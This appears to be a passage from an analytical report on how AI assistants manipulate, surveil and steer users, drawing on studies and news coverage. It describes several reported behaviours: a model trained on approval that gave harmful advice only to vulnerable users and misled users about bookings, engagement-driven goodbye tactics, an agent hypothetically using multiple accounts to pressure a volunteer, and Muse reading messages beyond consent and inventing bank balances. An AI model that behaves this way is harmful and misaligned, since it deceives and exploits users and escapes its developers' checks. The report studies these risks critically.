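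One might expect the good sense of most users to prevent this, but a model can learn to treat people differently. Suppose, with invented numbers, that honest advice earns approval from 60% of all users. Encouraging a harmful habit earns it from 90% of a vulnerable 2% and from 10% of everyone else. The average approval is then:

honest with everyone: 60%

harmful with everyone: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 10% = 11.6%

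harmful only with the vulnerable: 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 60% = 60.6%

The last policy scores highest. Its overall lead is only 0.6 points, but training adjusts the model conversation by conversation, and in conversations with vulnerable users approval rises from 60% to 90%. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, the model learned to identify the vulnerable 2% of users from clues in the information it had about them, and it gave the rest suitable advice. A developer who checked a random sample of conversations would mostly have seen good ones.

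Two attempted fixes worked only partly. Adding large amounts of safety training improved the model's scores on standard tests but barely reduced the harmful advice. When the researchers used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped lying about bookings but learned to talk users out of travelling, which the filter did not detect. For example, the assistant asked users whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather.

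Because the researchers designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, the experiment shows how such feedback affects training, but not how common that feedback is. Evidence from real users is milder. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), developers trained a model to earn more "love" reactions. People often gave these at the end of a chat, and the model learned to say "bye". The share of its messages containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes said goodbye on every turn to a user who was still typing. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 is a more serious case.

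A model trained on reactions learned to end conversations too early, while one trained on time spent would have an incentive to prolong them. In the experiment with Jessie, people stayed for 16 seconds after the neutral goodbye, 63 after the one that involved grabbing their arm, and 98 after the promise of one more thing. Training that rewarded time spent would favor both tactics over a polite farewell, because it would count time the same whether users were angry or happy. It is unknown whether any companion app learned its goodbyes this way.

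*Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) argues that critics should ask whether companies could foresee and prevent such results, rather than whether they intended them. This is a sensible standard for systems that learn from their users. A company may truthfully deny that it planned a habit, but after the 2024 experiments and the GPT-4o episode, it can hardly claim that nobody could have expected one.

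### Selling through conversation

Early in 2026, OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in the United States. They are labeled and appear separately from the answer, and OpenAI says that they do not influence what ChatGPT writes. Users can therefore treat them much as they would treat an advertisement beside a newspaper article. If a payment affected the answer itself, users could not tell from the label, because it marks only the advertisement.

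The financial scenarios in Sabour and colleagues' study resemble a paid recommendation of that kind, although no real seller was involved. An assistant favoured one product for a reason the buyer didn't know, and most people who talked to it switched to a worse choice. Sabour and colleagues point out that shoppers discount what advertisers say because they expect them to be selling something, but tend to take an assistant's advice as sincere.

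The effect on real purchases could be smaller, because the products had no brand names, the budget was not the participants' own, and they could not look up reviews. A shopper who has owned several fitness trackers would be harder to mislead. But a personal agent with access to its user's bank card can complete the purchase within the same conversation, before the user has had time to compare prices.

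Instinct and Meta have chosen commissions as a source of income, which carries the same risk as website software that keeps whichever design sells most. An agent could start using false urgency because it increases sales, and its provider would notice only if it also measured something like how many customers cancel or regret their bookings.

Companion apps often sell the conversation itself, but a manipulative reply to a goodbye gains them less than "14 times" suggests. If the laboratory result carried over, the fear-of-missing-out line would add 82 seconds to the 11% to 20% of conversations that end with a goodbye, or 9 to 16 seconds per conversation on average. An app with a million conversations a day would gain roughly 2,500 to 4,500 hours of use daily. That could be worthwhile for a company that earns money from time spent, and this line did not make people want to leave the app. The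 restraint line also kept people longer, but it raised their intention to quit from 46 to 74, which a company that looked only at session length would miss.

### Pressure on someone other than the user

An agent that can act online could also put pressure on people who never chose to talk to it. Suppose a user asks an agent to get a change into a free software project, and the volunteer who maintains the code rejects it. The agent could open several accounts and use each one to request the change. The volunteer might question a single stranger but give in to what looks like a group.

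An agent could apply such pressure without a warm persona, stored memory or a long relationship, and the volunteer would not see a warning shown on the user's screen. Training that rewarded the agent for finishing tasks could also produce this pressure without anyone asking for it, much as rewarding the booking assistant for approval taught it to lie.

The experiments on farewells, hidden aims and donations measured effects only on the person in the conversation, so they can't show how often an agent would treat an outsider this way.

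## Feeling watched by one's own assistant

An assistant can unsettle its user just by mentioning a name, a relative or a bank balance that the user doesn't remember sharing, even if it isn't pressing them to do anything. Some users who then suspect surveillance are right, while others are reacting to something the model made up.

### Names and inboxes

In April 2025, ChatGPT began addressing some users by name, although they said they had never told it their names. NDTV's *ChatGPT's "Creepy" Behaviour Irks Users* (2025) quotes a developer who hated this and another user who complained of lines such as "Daniel is working through XYZ" when ChatGPT was doing the work. A week earlier, OpenAI had let ChatGPT draw on all of a user's past chats. Some users blamed that change, but NDTV reports no confirmed cause.

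The users were right that ChatGPT had started using their names unprompted, but this is weak evidence of snooping. The provider probably already had the names, since people usually give one when they open an account and many have pasted in a signed email at some point. Its software could easily have added the name to the text that the model continues.

Early testers of Instinct, an agent that people text or phone, made more serious complaints in August 2026. TechCrunch reported them, and ClawBeat's *Instinct’s powerful AI assistant is raising privacy and security concerns* (2026) is a machine-written summary of that report. Testers said they could not at first delete the Gmail data Instinct had indexed, that it kept summarising their inboxes after they had disconnected them, and that it fetched sign-up codes on its own. Reading such codes is one of Instinct's normal functions, but the continued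 summaries are harder to excuse. Instinct may have been using a copy it had made earlier, or the connection may still have been open. Testers could tell which by checking whether the summaries mentioned any email that arrived after the disconnection.

Instinct's terms also gave the company a "perpetual and irrevocable" licence to train AI on users' material. They allowed it to collect screen captures and keyboard input, so users who accepted them had good reason to feel watched.

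### What Muse read and what it made up

In September 2026, Inc. magazine reported that Meta's agent Muse had accessed private texts in Apple's Messages app. According to ClawBeat's *Meta’s New Muse AI Agent May Be the Creepiest Ever Released* (2026), a summary of a Futurism article, Muse seemed to have done this by monitoring notifications without explicit permission. David Singleton, an executive at Meta's Superintelligence Labs, later explained how the scanning worked.

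An app with permission to read notifications can easily get around message encryption. The recipient's device decrypts each message, and the operating system then shows the sender and first lines in a notification, which the app also receives. In August, Fortune (2026) reported on a critic named Walsh, who objected to a plugin that lets ChatGPT read Apple's Messages on a Mac. Walsh accepted that the encryption was intact but compared the access to installing spyware.

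AppleInsider's *Meta Muse AI reportedly read Mac Messages without consent* (2026) went further, claiming that Muse uploaded old as well as new messages to Meta's cloud even when users had told it not to. Notifications alone could hardly account for that, because they show only new messages, so Muse would have needed some other access, such as permission to record the screen. Meta says that Mac users must allow screen recording and accessibility access, then confirm both on a separate settings page. People click through such pages without taking in what they permit, so Meta's account could be true and the users' surprise genuine. But Meta's account doesn't address the claim that Muse ignored an explicit refusal.

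TechRadar's *Meta Muse read a writer’s private messages without permission* also accuses Muse of lying about what it was doing. Whether or not a model can lie, it generates descriptions of its own access as it does any other text, so the permissions listed in the phone's settings are better evidence.

More cases emerged in November, when Reuters obtained posts that Meta employees had written on an internal forum. Paul (2026), in *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*, reports that Muse had dug into encrypted messages, invented information about purchases and sent people chats that seemed meant for somebody else. Ma (2026), in *This seems like an extreme privacy violation*, describes how Muse reminded one employee to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, though she was certain she had not given it access to other apps. A colleague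 then found that his Muse had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones. Meta's spokesperson replied that Android users must opt in to this, and that employees have different versions of Muse from the public. The colleague's finding and the spokesperson's reply could both be true if the staff version came with the permission switched on.

Another employee was chatting with Muse about tides and fishing weather when it added, "BTW, two bank updates", and gave balances of $2,722.58 at one bank and $5,899.57 at another. A member of the Muse team wrote that it appeared to be hallucinating, or stating falsehoods as fact. He blamed built-in prompts designed to engage users between sessions. If a prompt calls for an interesting update but contains no news, the model's most likely output is still an update, and updates about bank accounts contain exact figures. He added that these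 false statements tended to be about the most uncomfortable subjects, such as money and security.

Employees had feared that Muse was mixing up different people's accounts, which would be much worse than inventing a number, but Ma reports that the out-of-context messages proved to be hallucinations. The recipient can't tell the two errors apart without the company's records, since a stranger's real balance and an invented one both look wrong.

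The Signal reminder and the bank balances would feel much the same to the recipient. Muse had almost certainly read something in the first case and had read nothing in the second. A user who finds that a surprising message is false may conclude that the agent has no access to their accounts, but an agent that invents bank balances may still be reading their notifications.

### When people read the conversation

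People sometimes see or handle what users tell an AI assistant. *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information* (Smith, 2025) describes contract workers who review conversations with Meta's chatbots to improve the AI, and who said that people disclosed private details, including their real names. *Meta is testing human callers behind its Muse AI agent, Reuters reports* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Reuters report that contractors quietly placed some of the phone calls users had asked Muse to make. Someone who told Muse to book a medical appointment could therefore have shared the reason with a stranger. Meta's staff raised privacy concerns about the calls.

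A program called Sentinel checks whatever leaves Muse's virtual computer and asks the user for approval if no existing rule covers it. That limits what the agent can send out, but Meta controls the machines and could technically look inside them, as Singleton acknowledged to SiliconANGLE. Meta's policy forbids this, and users have to trust the company to follow it.

Companies also read conversations for safety. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when its systems detect a user planning to harm other people, they pass the conversation to a small team of human reviewers, who can ban the account. If the reviewers see an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others, OpenAI may refer the case to the police. It said it was not then referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. Such a policy can be justified, but it means that users who feel alone with ChatGPT are mistaken.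 Few people write threats, but novelists and angry spouses write things that resemble them, and users can't see which of their messages the software has flagged.

### Storing a fact and inferring one

Even when nobody else reads a conversation, a model can infer more from it than the user meant to tell. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes memory, which keeps what a user said, from inference, which draws conclusions the user never stated. In the paper's example, Alice asks an assistant to help write a short email to her manager requesting sick leave.

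Suppose Alice writes in an email that she woke up with a fever again and can still send a client's documents tonight. A memory system could store those two facts, then combine them with general knowledge about workplaces to infer things she didn't say. The word "again" suggests a continuing health problem. Her offer to work in the evening suggests that she feels under pressure while ill. In a similar example, the researchers' software assigned 78% confidence to that conclusion. The email's tone also hints at her rank and how she gets on with her manager.

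If the assistant later mentions the fever, Alice may remember telling it. But if it advises her on coping with a demanding boss, she can search her old chats and find that she never described her boss that way, so she may suspect that it has read something else. An inference can also be wrong from the start, whereas a stored fact usually becomes wrong only when circumstances change. Alice may like her manager and have offered to work because she was bored.

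### What ChatGPT's memory contains

Audits show that real memory files contain both facts and inferences. For *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Das and colleagues, 2026), 80 ChatGPT users in Europe, the United States and a few other places donated the records that European data protection law entitles people to request. The records of 65 of these users contained 2,050 memory entries in total.

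Only 84 entries, or 4%, followed a message containing a request such as "remember" or "note that". ChatGPT created the other 96% without any request that the researchers could detect. They searched for set phrases, so they will have missed requests in unusual wording, but probably too few to change the overall finding. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account that the early notes were mostly responses to strong cues.

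About 28% of the entries contained personal data as European law defines it, and 7% contained data in specially protected categories, most often health. According to OpenAI's documentation, ChatGPT was trained not to store sensitive information unprompted, yet 35 of the 65 users had at least one entry with data in a protected category. Another language model classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 73% of the time on personal data, so these percentages are approximate. It was more reliable at identifying psychological information (93% agreement), which appeared in 52% of entries. Most of this information concerned what users wanted, but one entry recorded a user's fear of failure in career decisions.

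Dash and colleagues conclude that the entries are mostly faithful, and report that 84% are directly grounded in what users said. But 84% is actually the average share of an entry's words that also appear in the user's messages and earlier memories. An entry could score well on this measure and still be misleading, and an old error in memory would count as support for a new one. In a more informative test, a language model classified 77% of entries as stated or paraphrased from the record, 14% as logical inferences, 5% as weakly supported and 4% as unsupported. Some of the unsupported entries may have come from uploaded files that the model wasn't given. In others, ChatGPT recorded a request as a trait. For example, when one person asked for bands like Nirvana, it recorded "User likes Nirvana."

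A larger, quicker audit found that users had asked for even fewer of the memories. *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* used a language model to label 12,112 memories from 766 users, and only 0.6% showed any sign that the user had asked for them. Around 65% recorded nothing more sensitive than a preference, a project or a working habit. The most sensitive included a database username with its password and a list of psychiatric drugs with doses. Garimella calls the analysis a first pass that may contain errors, since it took a few hours and cost less than $10.

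Memory also holds information about people who have never used the assistant. More than a quarter of the users in that audit had entries that identified somebody else, such as a child, a colleague or a former partner. Entries that are harmless on their own can also be revealing together. Knowing that a user lives in Berlin isn't enough to find them, but also knowing their employer and their pregnant wife's first name could be.

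Both audits examined the short notes that ChatGPT saved during chats. OpenAI has since relied more on its background process, so the share of entries that users request may now be even lower. The audits also can't show how often a stored note affected a later reply, which is when a user would notice it.

### Curiosity and discomfort

To find out how people react to what a model could infer about them, Monteiro and colleagues built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT history and displays possible inferences, each linked to the messages behind it. Eighteen American users explored their own results, then each rated about twelve inferences, for a total of 215. Users picked half of the inferences they rated, and the tool chose the other half as especially sensitive.

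The 18 participants were more interested (an average of 4.33 on a five-point scale) than upset (1.67), and their average comfort with an inference was 3.97 out of 5. One compared the results to a journal. But 14 were uncomfortable with at least one inference. One woman had used ChatGPT while caring for someone and taking demanding courses. An inference about her perseverance under strain reminded her of the struggles of that time, and she was taken aback by how much she had shared with OpenAI.

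Discomfort was greatest when an inference was both intrusive and surprising. The 23 such inferences had an average comfort rating of 1.74, compared with 3.17 for 12 that were intrusive but expected, and 4.82 for 82 that were neither. Surprise also changed the nature of the objection, with fifteen participants wondering how the system could have known as well as whether it should. The Meta employee asked something similar about her sister's message.

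Participants were more often uncomfortable with inaccurate inferences than with accurate ones. They rated 166 of the inferences as accurate and were uncomfortable with 15 of these, or 9%. They rated about 34 as inaccurate and were uncomfortable with 22 of these, or roughly two-thirds. In one case, the tool treated a detail from a job advertisement the user had pasted in as a fact about the user. In another, it treated a single request as a habit.

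Accurate inferences bothered people when the inferences were unrelated to their reason for using ChatGPT. A participant who used it mainly for work didn't want it to remember anything about family or emotions. Others worried about unpublished research or about legal records connected with gender identity.

Participants' comfort also depended on who would use the inference. Average comfort was 3.75 if ChatGPT used it to improve later conversations, 2.58 if advertisers used it to target participants, and 2.34 if outside tools used it to act on their behalf. Personal agents combine the first and third uses. However, participants had little experience with agents, and about half didn't clearly distinguish advertisers from tools that act on a user's behalf.

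The study is small, and its participants were mostly daily users who knew a good deal about AI. They were also reacting to the researchers' inferences, since nobody outside OpenAI can see exactly what ChatGPT infers about a person.

### How users think memory works

Chen, Molina and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 users about ChatGPT's memory for *AI Never Forgets*. Most were unpleasantly surprised when they learned what ChatGPT remembered about them. They saw its memory as more detailed and accurate than a person's, unable to forget, and without emotion. Yet they also thought memory could help build a relationship with the assistant, as it does between people.

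This needn't conflict with the curiosity that Monteiro and colleagues found. Someone who is comfortable with eleven inferences but appalled by a twelfth gives a high average rating, and may well talk about the twelfth in an interview.

Surprise also depends on what people believed beforehand. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 mostly young and highly educated people in China. Some thought memory lasted only as long as one chat window. Others thought the company added their conversations to the model's training data, so private details might come out in a stranger's chat. Some pictured a system that summarises each conversation and picks out points to keep, which is closest to how ChatGPT's memory works. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

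These beliefs lead to different mistakes. A person who expects each new chat to start from nothing may confide freely, then be alarmed when the assistant refers to something from months earlier. Someone who expects everything to end up in training data may withhold details that would have improved the advice. Correct information doesn't always reassure people. One participant knew how to delete a memory but doubted that the company would remove it from its database.

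### Five days with a personalised adviser

Interviews have no comparison group, so they can't show whether personalisation itself causes discomfort. *Tailored to you*, by Akbulut and colleagues, reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial that had one. The 992 participants talked to an AI about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day, on set topics such as showing appreciation or keeping boundaries.

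The researchers randomly assigned participants to three versions. The control version received no information about them, the memory version received a summary of their earlier sessions, and the survey version received a description based on a long questionnaire about their personality, life events and hobbies. All participants had filled in the questionnaire before the trial. In a pilot, the model had sometimes intensified the emotion in a conversation, so the researchers instructed all versions to avoid this.

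The table compares the two personalised versions with the control version, in standard deviations. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Outcome | Memory | Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Felt that the AI knew them and tailored its replies | +0.67* | +0.79* |
| Found the AI creepy | −0.11 | −0.04 |
| Regretted what they had shared or decided | +0.08 | +0.13 |
| Willing to take its advice, after the first session | −0.35* | −0.41* |
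| Described the conversation as deep and intimate, after the first session | −0.12 | +0.01 |
| Accepted impossible suggestions in a final task | +0.05 | +0.07 |
| Accepted plausible suggestions in that task | +0.17* | +0.10 |
| Thought it acceptable to ask chatbots for advice, after the trial | −0.23* | −0.16* |

People clearly noticed the personalisation, but it didn't make the AI seem creepier. The estimates make an increase in creepiness of much more than 0.1 SD unlikely under these conditions. The small rises in regret could be due to chance. The statistical tests don't support either suggestion in one of the paper's captions, that memory may reduce creepiness or that the survey version may increase regret.

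Even in the first session, when the memory version had no memories to use, its users were less willing to take advice than the control group. That is hard to explain as a reaction against an AI that knows too much, which Akbulut and colleagues suggest as a possible cause. The memory version did have extra instructions on how to personalise, and their wording may have made its advice less appealing, perhaps by producing strained attempts at a personal touch. The same explanation could cover most of the effect in the survey group, where the AI did know things about users from the start. Willingness rose in all groups over the five days, and fastest in the survey group, whose gap with the control group roughly halved.

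Memory may have led people to disclose more. Participants in every group revealed more personal information as the days passed, and the number of disclosures grew about 60% faster with the memory version. Averaged over all sessions, users of the memory version made 3.34 disclosures, compared with 3.04 in the control group, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Participants' own ratings of how much they had shared didn't differ between the groups. If the count is right, people told the AI more without noticing, but the count doesn't measure how sensitive the disclosures were. The researchers had not preregistered it as a main outcome.

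Time mattered more than personalisation for several other outcomes. All groups came to see the AI as more competent and useful. By the end, they also found it more acceptable to share intimate information with an AI, and were more comfortable asking the AI for advice than asking friends or experts. The control and memory groups had become less comfortable asking other people, while the survey group had not. The survey group may have differed because an AI working from a questionnaire seems more like a machine and less like a substitute for a friend, but the trial didn't test this.

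### Volunteers and people surprised at home

The trial gives little reason to think that personalisation is inherently creepy. But it can't show that the Meta employee overreacted, because it left out most of what made her experience disturbing.

In Monteiro and colleagues' terms, the trial tested personalisation with most of the surprise removed. Participants had come to talk about their relationships, and they had typed in the information themselves, at most a few days or weeks earlier. When the AI mentioned a sister, they could easily work out where that detail came from. The AI had instructions not to speculate beyond what they had told it, so it would not have drawn conclusions like those about Alice. It also never read their email or wrote to them first.

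About 10% of the volunteers who completed the first session dropped out later, at similar rates in all three groups, so the personalised versions didn't drive noticeably more people away. But volunteers differ from the public, and the people most likely to object may never have signed up. Somebody who hates the idea of a company keeping notes on their marriage is unlikely to fill in a long personal questionnaire for pay.

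Complaints from ordinary users are biased in the opposite direction. People who find a reminder useful seldom post about it, and reporters look for people who found it sinister. Because millions of people use Muse, a few dozen alarming stories could reflect either a rare fault or a common one that most users never mention.

In a closer test, researchers would give an agent real access to volunteers' email for a month and have it mention, without warning, something it had read weeks before. The volunteers would have agreed to the access in general, as Muse's users do, but would not expect the agent to bring up that particular message. Researchers could vary whether the agent explained where it had found the information. If an explanation such as "from your sister's message this morning" removed most of the discomfort, the problem would be mainly surprise; otherwise, people would be objecting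 to the access itself.

### Self-censorship

People who feel watched may change what they say. In *The Risks of the 'Observer Effect' from Being Watched by AI*, Saha (2025) fears that chatbots will lose their value as a place to think aloud once users believe someone is recording and studying their words. In one of Saha's studies, people who knew researchers were monitoring their social media posted less often, expressed fewer emotions or chose more "appropriate" language. But social media posts already have an audience, and people may behave differently when they believe they are alone with a machine.

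Some chatbot users report holding back. In the interviews by Zhang and colleagues, one participant left out significant personal data and another erased identifying details before pasting in text. Others refused to use memory at all. The researchers suggest that a sense of constant monitoring could erode free expression, but they didn't measure what people left unsaid. Withholding a bank card number is sensible, but someone asking about chest pain could be harmed if they leave out a drug they take because they don't want it on record.

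In the DeepMind trial, by contrast, people disclosed more each day, and possibly most to the version that remembered them. They knew they were in a study, so people don't always hold back when they know they're being observed. Perhaps they trusted the researchers, or stopped thinking about them once they were absorbed in the conversation. The second explanation would also fit the interviews, where people held back after thinking about who might see their data.

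If so, self-censorship should rise after an incident like the Signal reminder and fade as people forget it. People who never hear of human review should hardly censor themselves. An experiment could test part of this by telling a random half of an assistant's users, before they type, that a person may read the conversation. Comparing the two groups' questions about health, money and family would show what the notice deterred people from asking.

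## Feeling steered, and being steered without noticing

People who worry that someone is reading their messages can choose what to type, but they have less control over what influences the reply. In September 2025, many ChatGPT users found that they couldn't always choose which model answered them.

### A different model for emotional messages

Subscribers who had selected GPT-4o noticed that some replies suddenly sounded cooler and more careful, often just after they had written something emotional. They suspected that OpenAI was passing those messages to another model. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, confirmed on X that the company was testing a safety router, software that checks each message and chooses which model should answer it. The router could send messages on sensitive or emotional subjects to GPT-5 or to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before replying. The switch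 was temporary, and ChatGPT would say which model was active if the user asked.

OpenAI had announced at the start of the month that it would send conversations showing acute distress to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. A week earlier, the parents of a 16-year-old who had killed himself had sued the company over his conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI had also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long conversations, and said reasoning models followed its safety guidelines more consistently.

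Users objected that they had paid for a choice of model and were not getting it. Many said the router reacted to ordinary grief, affection or fiction, and that OpenAI was treating adults like children. They also disliked that, although the policy was public, they could find out about a particular switch only if they suspected it and asked.

Both sides could be right, because acute distress is rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 of every 100,000 messages come from people in acute distress. A router that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 messages correctly and 999 by mistake. It would catch nearly all the messages it was meant to catch, but about eleven of every twelve people it affected would have a fair complaint.

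In early October, OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant, its faster model, to respond better to distress and began routing the sensitive parts of conversations to it. Later that month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company's caution had made ChatGPT less useful and enjoyable for many people who had no mental health problems, and promised to relax the restrictions. OpenAI continued the routing, and in February 2026 it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT.

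### Following the assistant's suggestions

A change of model is unusual, but assistants often propose what to talk about next. A reply that ends "Would you like me to turn this into a weekly plan?" is conversational steering, whether or not the user says yes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT does this and how often people go along with it.

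Three hundred people in the United States and four European countries requested their ChatGPT histories from OpenAI and donated them. The histories contain about 825,000 exchanges from December 2022 to January 2026, each a user's message and ChatGPT's reply. The donors wrote most of these messages without expecting a researcher to see them, which makes them better evidence of ordinary use than conversations held for an experiment. But donors needed at least 100 conversations to qualify, so the sample leaves out occasional users.

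GPT-4o classified each exchange, which consisted of a message from ChatGPT and the user's next message. It checked them against the statement that the user had accepted the proposed follow-up or supplied the information ChatGPT had asked for. If the messages supported the statement, the exchange counted as a followed suggestion. If they contradicted it, the suggestion counted as declined. All other exchanges counted as having no suggestion. If ChatGPT gave a soup recipe and offered to write a shopping list, "Yes please" would count as following the suggestion, while "How long does it keep?" would count as declining it, even though the user may have had a more pressing question.

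ChatGPT made a steering suggestion in about 43% of exchanges, and users followed about 43% of those suggestions. Of all exchanges, users followed a suggestion in 18.3% and declined one in 24.6%, and the other 57.1% contained no suggestion.

The change over time was much larger. Before OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, about 11% of conversations contained at least one followed suggestion. The share later rose to almost 50%. Part of this increase could come from longer conversations, because one followed suggestion is enough for the whole conversation to count. If users followed a suggestion in 18.3% of exchanges, independently each time, the chance of at least one in a conversation of *n* exchanges would be:

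1 − (1 − 0.183)ⁿ

That is 33% for two exchanges and 70% for six. Longer conversations can't explain everything, because the share of exchanges without any suggestion also fell after the release. ChatGPT was making suggestions in a larger share of exchanges, without anyone having to change a setting.

Karnam and colleagues also found that conversations with steering ran longer, and they suggest that successful steering deepens conversations. The arithmetic above could also explain this, because a longer conversation has more chances to include a suggestion that the user follows.

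GPT-4o's labels matched those of human coders 75% of the time in a check of 262 exchanges. Because a quarter did not match, the exact percentages are less reliable than the direction of the trend.

Even perfect labels would not show that ChatGPT manipulated anyone. The coding treats a request for information as steering, so a user who mentions a headache and answers "How long have you had it?" counts as having followed a suggestion, even though a doctor would ask the same question. The user may also have been about to ask for what ChatGPT offered, in which case the offer didn't change the conversation's direction. An offer at the end of a reply is visible, so it isn't manipulation under the hidden-influence test. It might still be manipulative by Klenk's test if training had made such offers common because they keep people talking, whether or not they help. To measure the offers' effect,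 OpenAI could remove them for a random half of users and compare how the conversations develop.

People followed suggestions most often when they treated ChatGPT as a companion. They followed at least one in about 42% of those conversations, compared with 34% when they used it as an assistant and 25% as an adviser. People seeking advice were also the most likely to decline suggestions, perhaps because they had come with a specific question.

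Users revealed personal information in about 60% of conversations in which they followed a suggestion and about 40% of those in which they only declined suggestions. This difference does not by itself show that steering leads users to reveal more, because the two measures overlap. If ChatGPT asks a user's age and the user answers, the same message counts as both following a suggestion and disclosing personal information.

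### Three stocks and a personal argument

*Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026) reports an experiment with 240 American adults who had invested in shares before. The experiment examined whether people felt steered and what they would have decided otherwise, which donated conversations can't show.

Participants saw real price charts and financial figures for three pharmaceutical companies, labelled A, B and C, with one argument for buying each company's shares and one against. They ranked the three as long-term investments, said how likely they would be to invest in each, and explained their reasons. They then discussed the companies with GPT-5.4 for up to ten minutes, sending at least five messages, and ranked them again. The instructions said that keeping the first ranking was as acceptable as changing it.

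The researchers chose companies that an investor could reasonably rank in any order. The software assigned the AI one of the six possible rankings in advance, regardless of the participant's opinion, and the AI presented it as its own judgement. The AI always argued in the same six steps, from an opening statement through comparisons of the stocks to a summary. It could use only the facts on the screen, and it reminded participants that the decision was theirs.

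For a random half of the participants, the AI matched its manner to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks with extraverts. For a separately chosen random half, it tailored its arguments to their circumstances and values. Every tailored reply had to connect the case for a stock to something in the person's life, such as their job, age, income or household. The AI that didn't tailor its arguments still knew the participant's first ranking and reasons, so the comparison shows what personal details added to a conversation that already responded to the person.

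Tailoring made people more likely to change their ranking. With it, 59.2% did so, compared with 35.0% without it, and the 95% interval for the difference is roughly 12 to 36 percentage points. The table shows the averages for the other main outcomes. To measure distance from the AI's ranking, the researchers added up how many places each stock would have to move to match it. Someone who ranked the stocks B, A, C when the AI favoured A, B, C was 2 away, so adopting the AI's order counted as moving 2 closer.

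| Outcome | Not tailored | Tailored |
|---|---|---|
| Movement towards the AI's ranking | 0.98 | 1.48 |
| Total change in ranking, in any direction | 1.02 | 1.72 |
| Shift in likelihood of investing, towards the AI's view (−200 to 200) | 27.4 | 27.6 |
| Felt influenced by the AI (1–7) | 4.46 | 5.20 |
| Quality of the replies (1–7) | 5.92 | 5.86 |
| Whether the AI's ranking was right (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.42 |
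| Willingness to use the AI again (1–7) | 5.38 | 5.29 |
| Likeability (1–5) | 4.19 | 4.00 |
| Intelligence (1–5) | 4.26 | 4.18 |
| Trust in its performance (0–7) | 5.25 | 5.41 |
| Trust in its morals (0–7) | 4.98 | 5.05 |

Participants noticed the tailoring and felt more influenced than other participants did, by 0.41 SD. Yet none of their seven ratings of the AI itself, including how correct and trustworthy it was, differed reliably. In the DeepMind trial of a relationship adviser, people also noticed the personalisation but didn't find the AI creepier.

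The study can't rule out small differences in these ratings. For six of the seven, a difference of more than 0.4 SD is unlikely, but the researchers chose that limit after collecting the data, and it is about as large as the effect on felt influence. The tailoring may have made the AI slightly less likeable (−0.24 SD), though this could be chance.

When people said how likely they were to invest, their answers moved about 27 points towards the AI's view whether or not its arguments were tailored to them. Tailoring changed how they ranked the stocks but not, on this measure, how much they wanted to own them. It may have mattered mainly in close calls, where a small change in opinion is enough to swap two companies. Tailoring increased the total change in rankings by 0.70 but movement towards the AI's ranking by only 0.50, so not every additional change favoured the AI.

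Matching people's personality had less effect. It raised the share who changed their ranking from 40.8% to 53.3%, but this difference was not reliable after correcting for testing several outcomes. On average, matching brought people no closer to the AI's ranking. Participants found the matched style harder to notice than the personal arguments, so a stronger imitation might have more effect.

Tailoring had added little in the large British experiments on politics, but personal circumstances bear more directly on an investment. Here, however, the software picked the recommendation before the conversation began. A 60-year-old might have heard that their age favoured Company A or, with a different draw, that it favoured Company C. The personal details made the argument sound like advice fitted to the listener.

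People who disagreed more with the AI at the start tended to move further towards it (a correlation of 0.40) but were less likely to think its ranking was right (−0.23). Rahman and colleagues take this as a sign that scepticism doesn't protect people from influence. A less troubling reading is that people who already agreed with the AI had no room to move closer, while someone who started at the opposite extreme could move halfway and still have doubts.

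Less experienced investors felt more influenced than experienced ones (5.14 compared with 4.29). More of them also changed their rankings, 52.0% compared with 38.6%, though that gap could be due to chance. Their sense of being influenced was probably accurate, but part of it may have come from noticing that they had changed their minds, since they rated the AI's influence just after re-ranking the stocks.

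The participants didn't invest any money, and people might resist more with their own savings at stake. The participants also supplied their personal details themselves, whereas an agent linked to a bank account could base its arguments on facts its user never offered.

### When people hand over their judgement

The AI in the stock experiment had a conclusion to defend, but in ordinary conversations the user often supplies the conclusion and the assistant agrees. For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for the damage this can do.

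The researchers call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. Anthropic, where some of the researchers work, gives the example of a user who asks whether their partner is being manipulative. If Claude confirms this without question, the user's picture of the relationship may become less accurate. If Claude tells the user to put self-protection before communication, that advice may displace what the user cares about. If Claude drafts an angry message and the user sends it unchanged, they may have done something they wouldn't have done alone.

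A transcript rarely shows what a person's values are, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment *potential*, or whether a conversation was of a kind that could have these results. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had occurred, such as regret or action taken on a false belief.

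| What is distorted | Moderate potential | Severe potential | Signs that it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Value judgements | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 | None found |
| Actions | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 5,600 |

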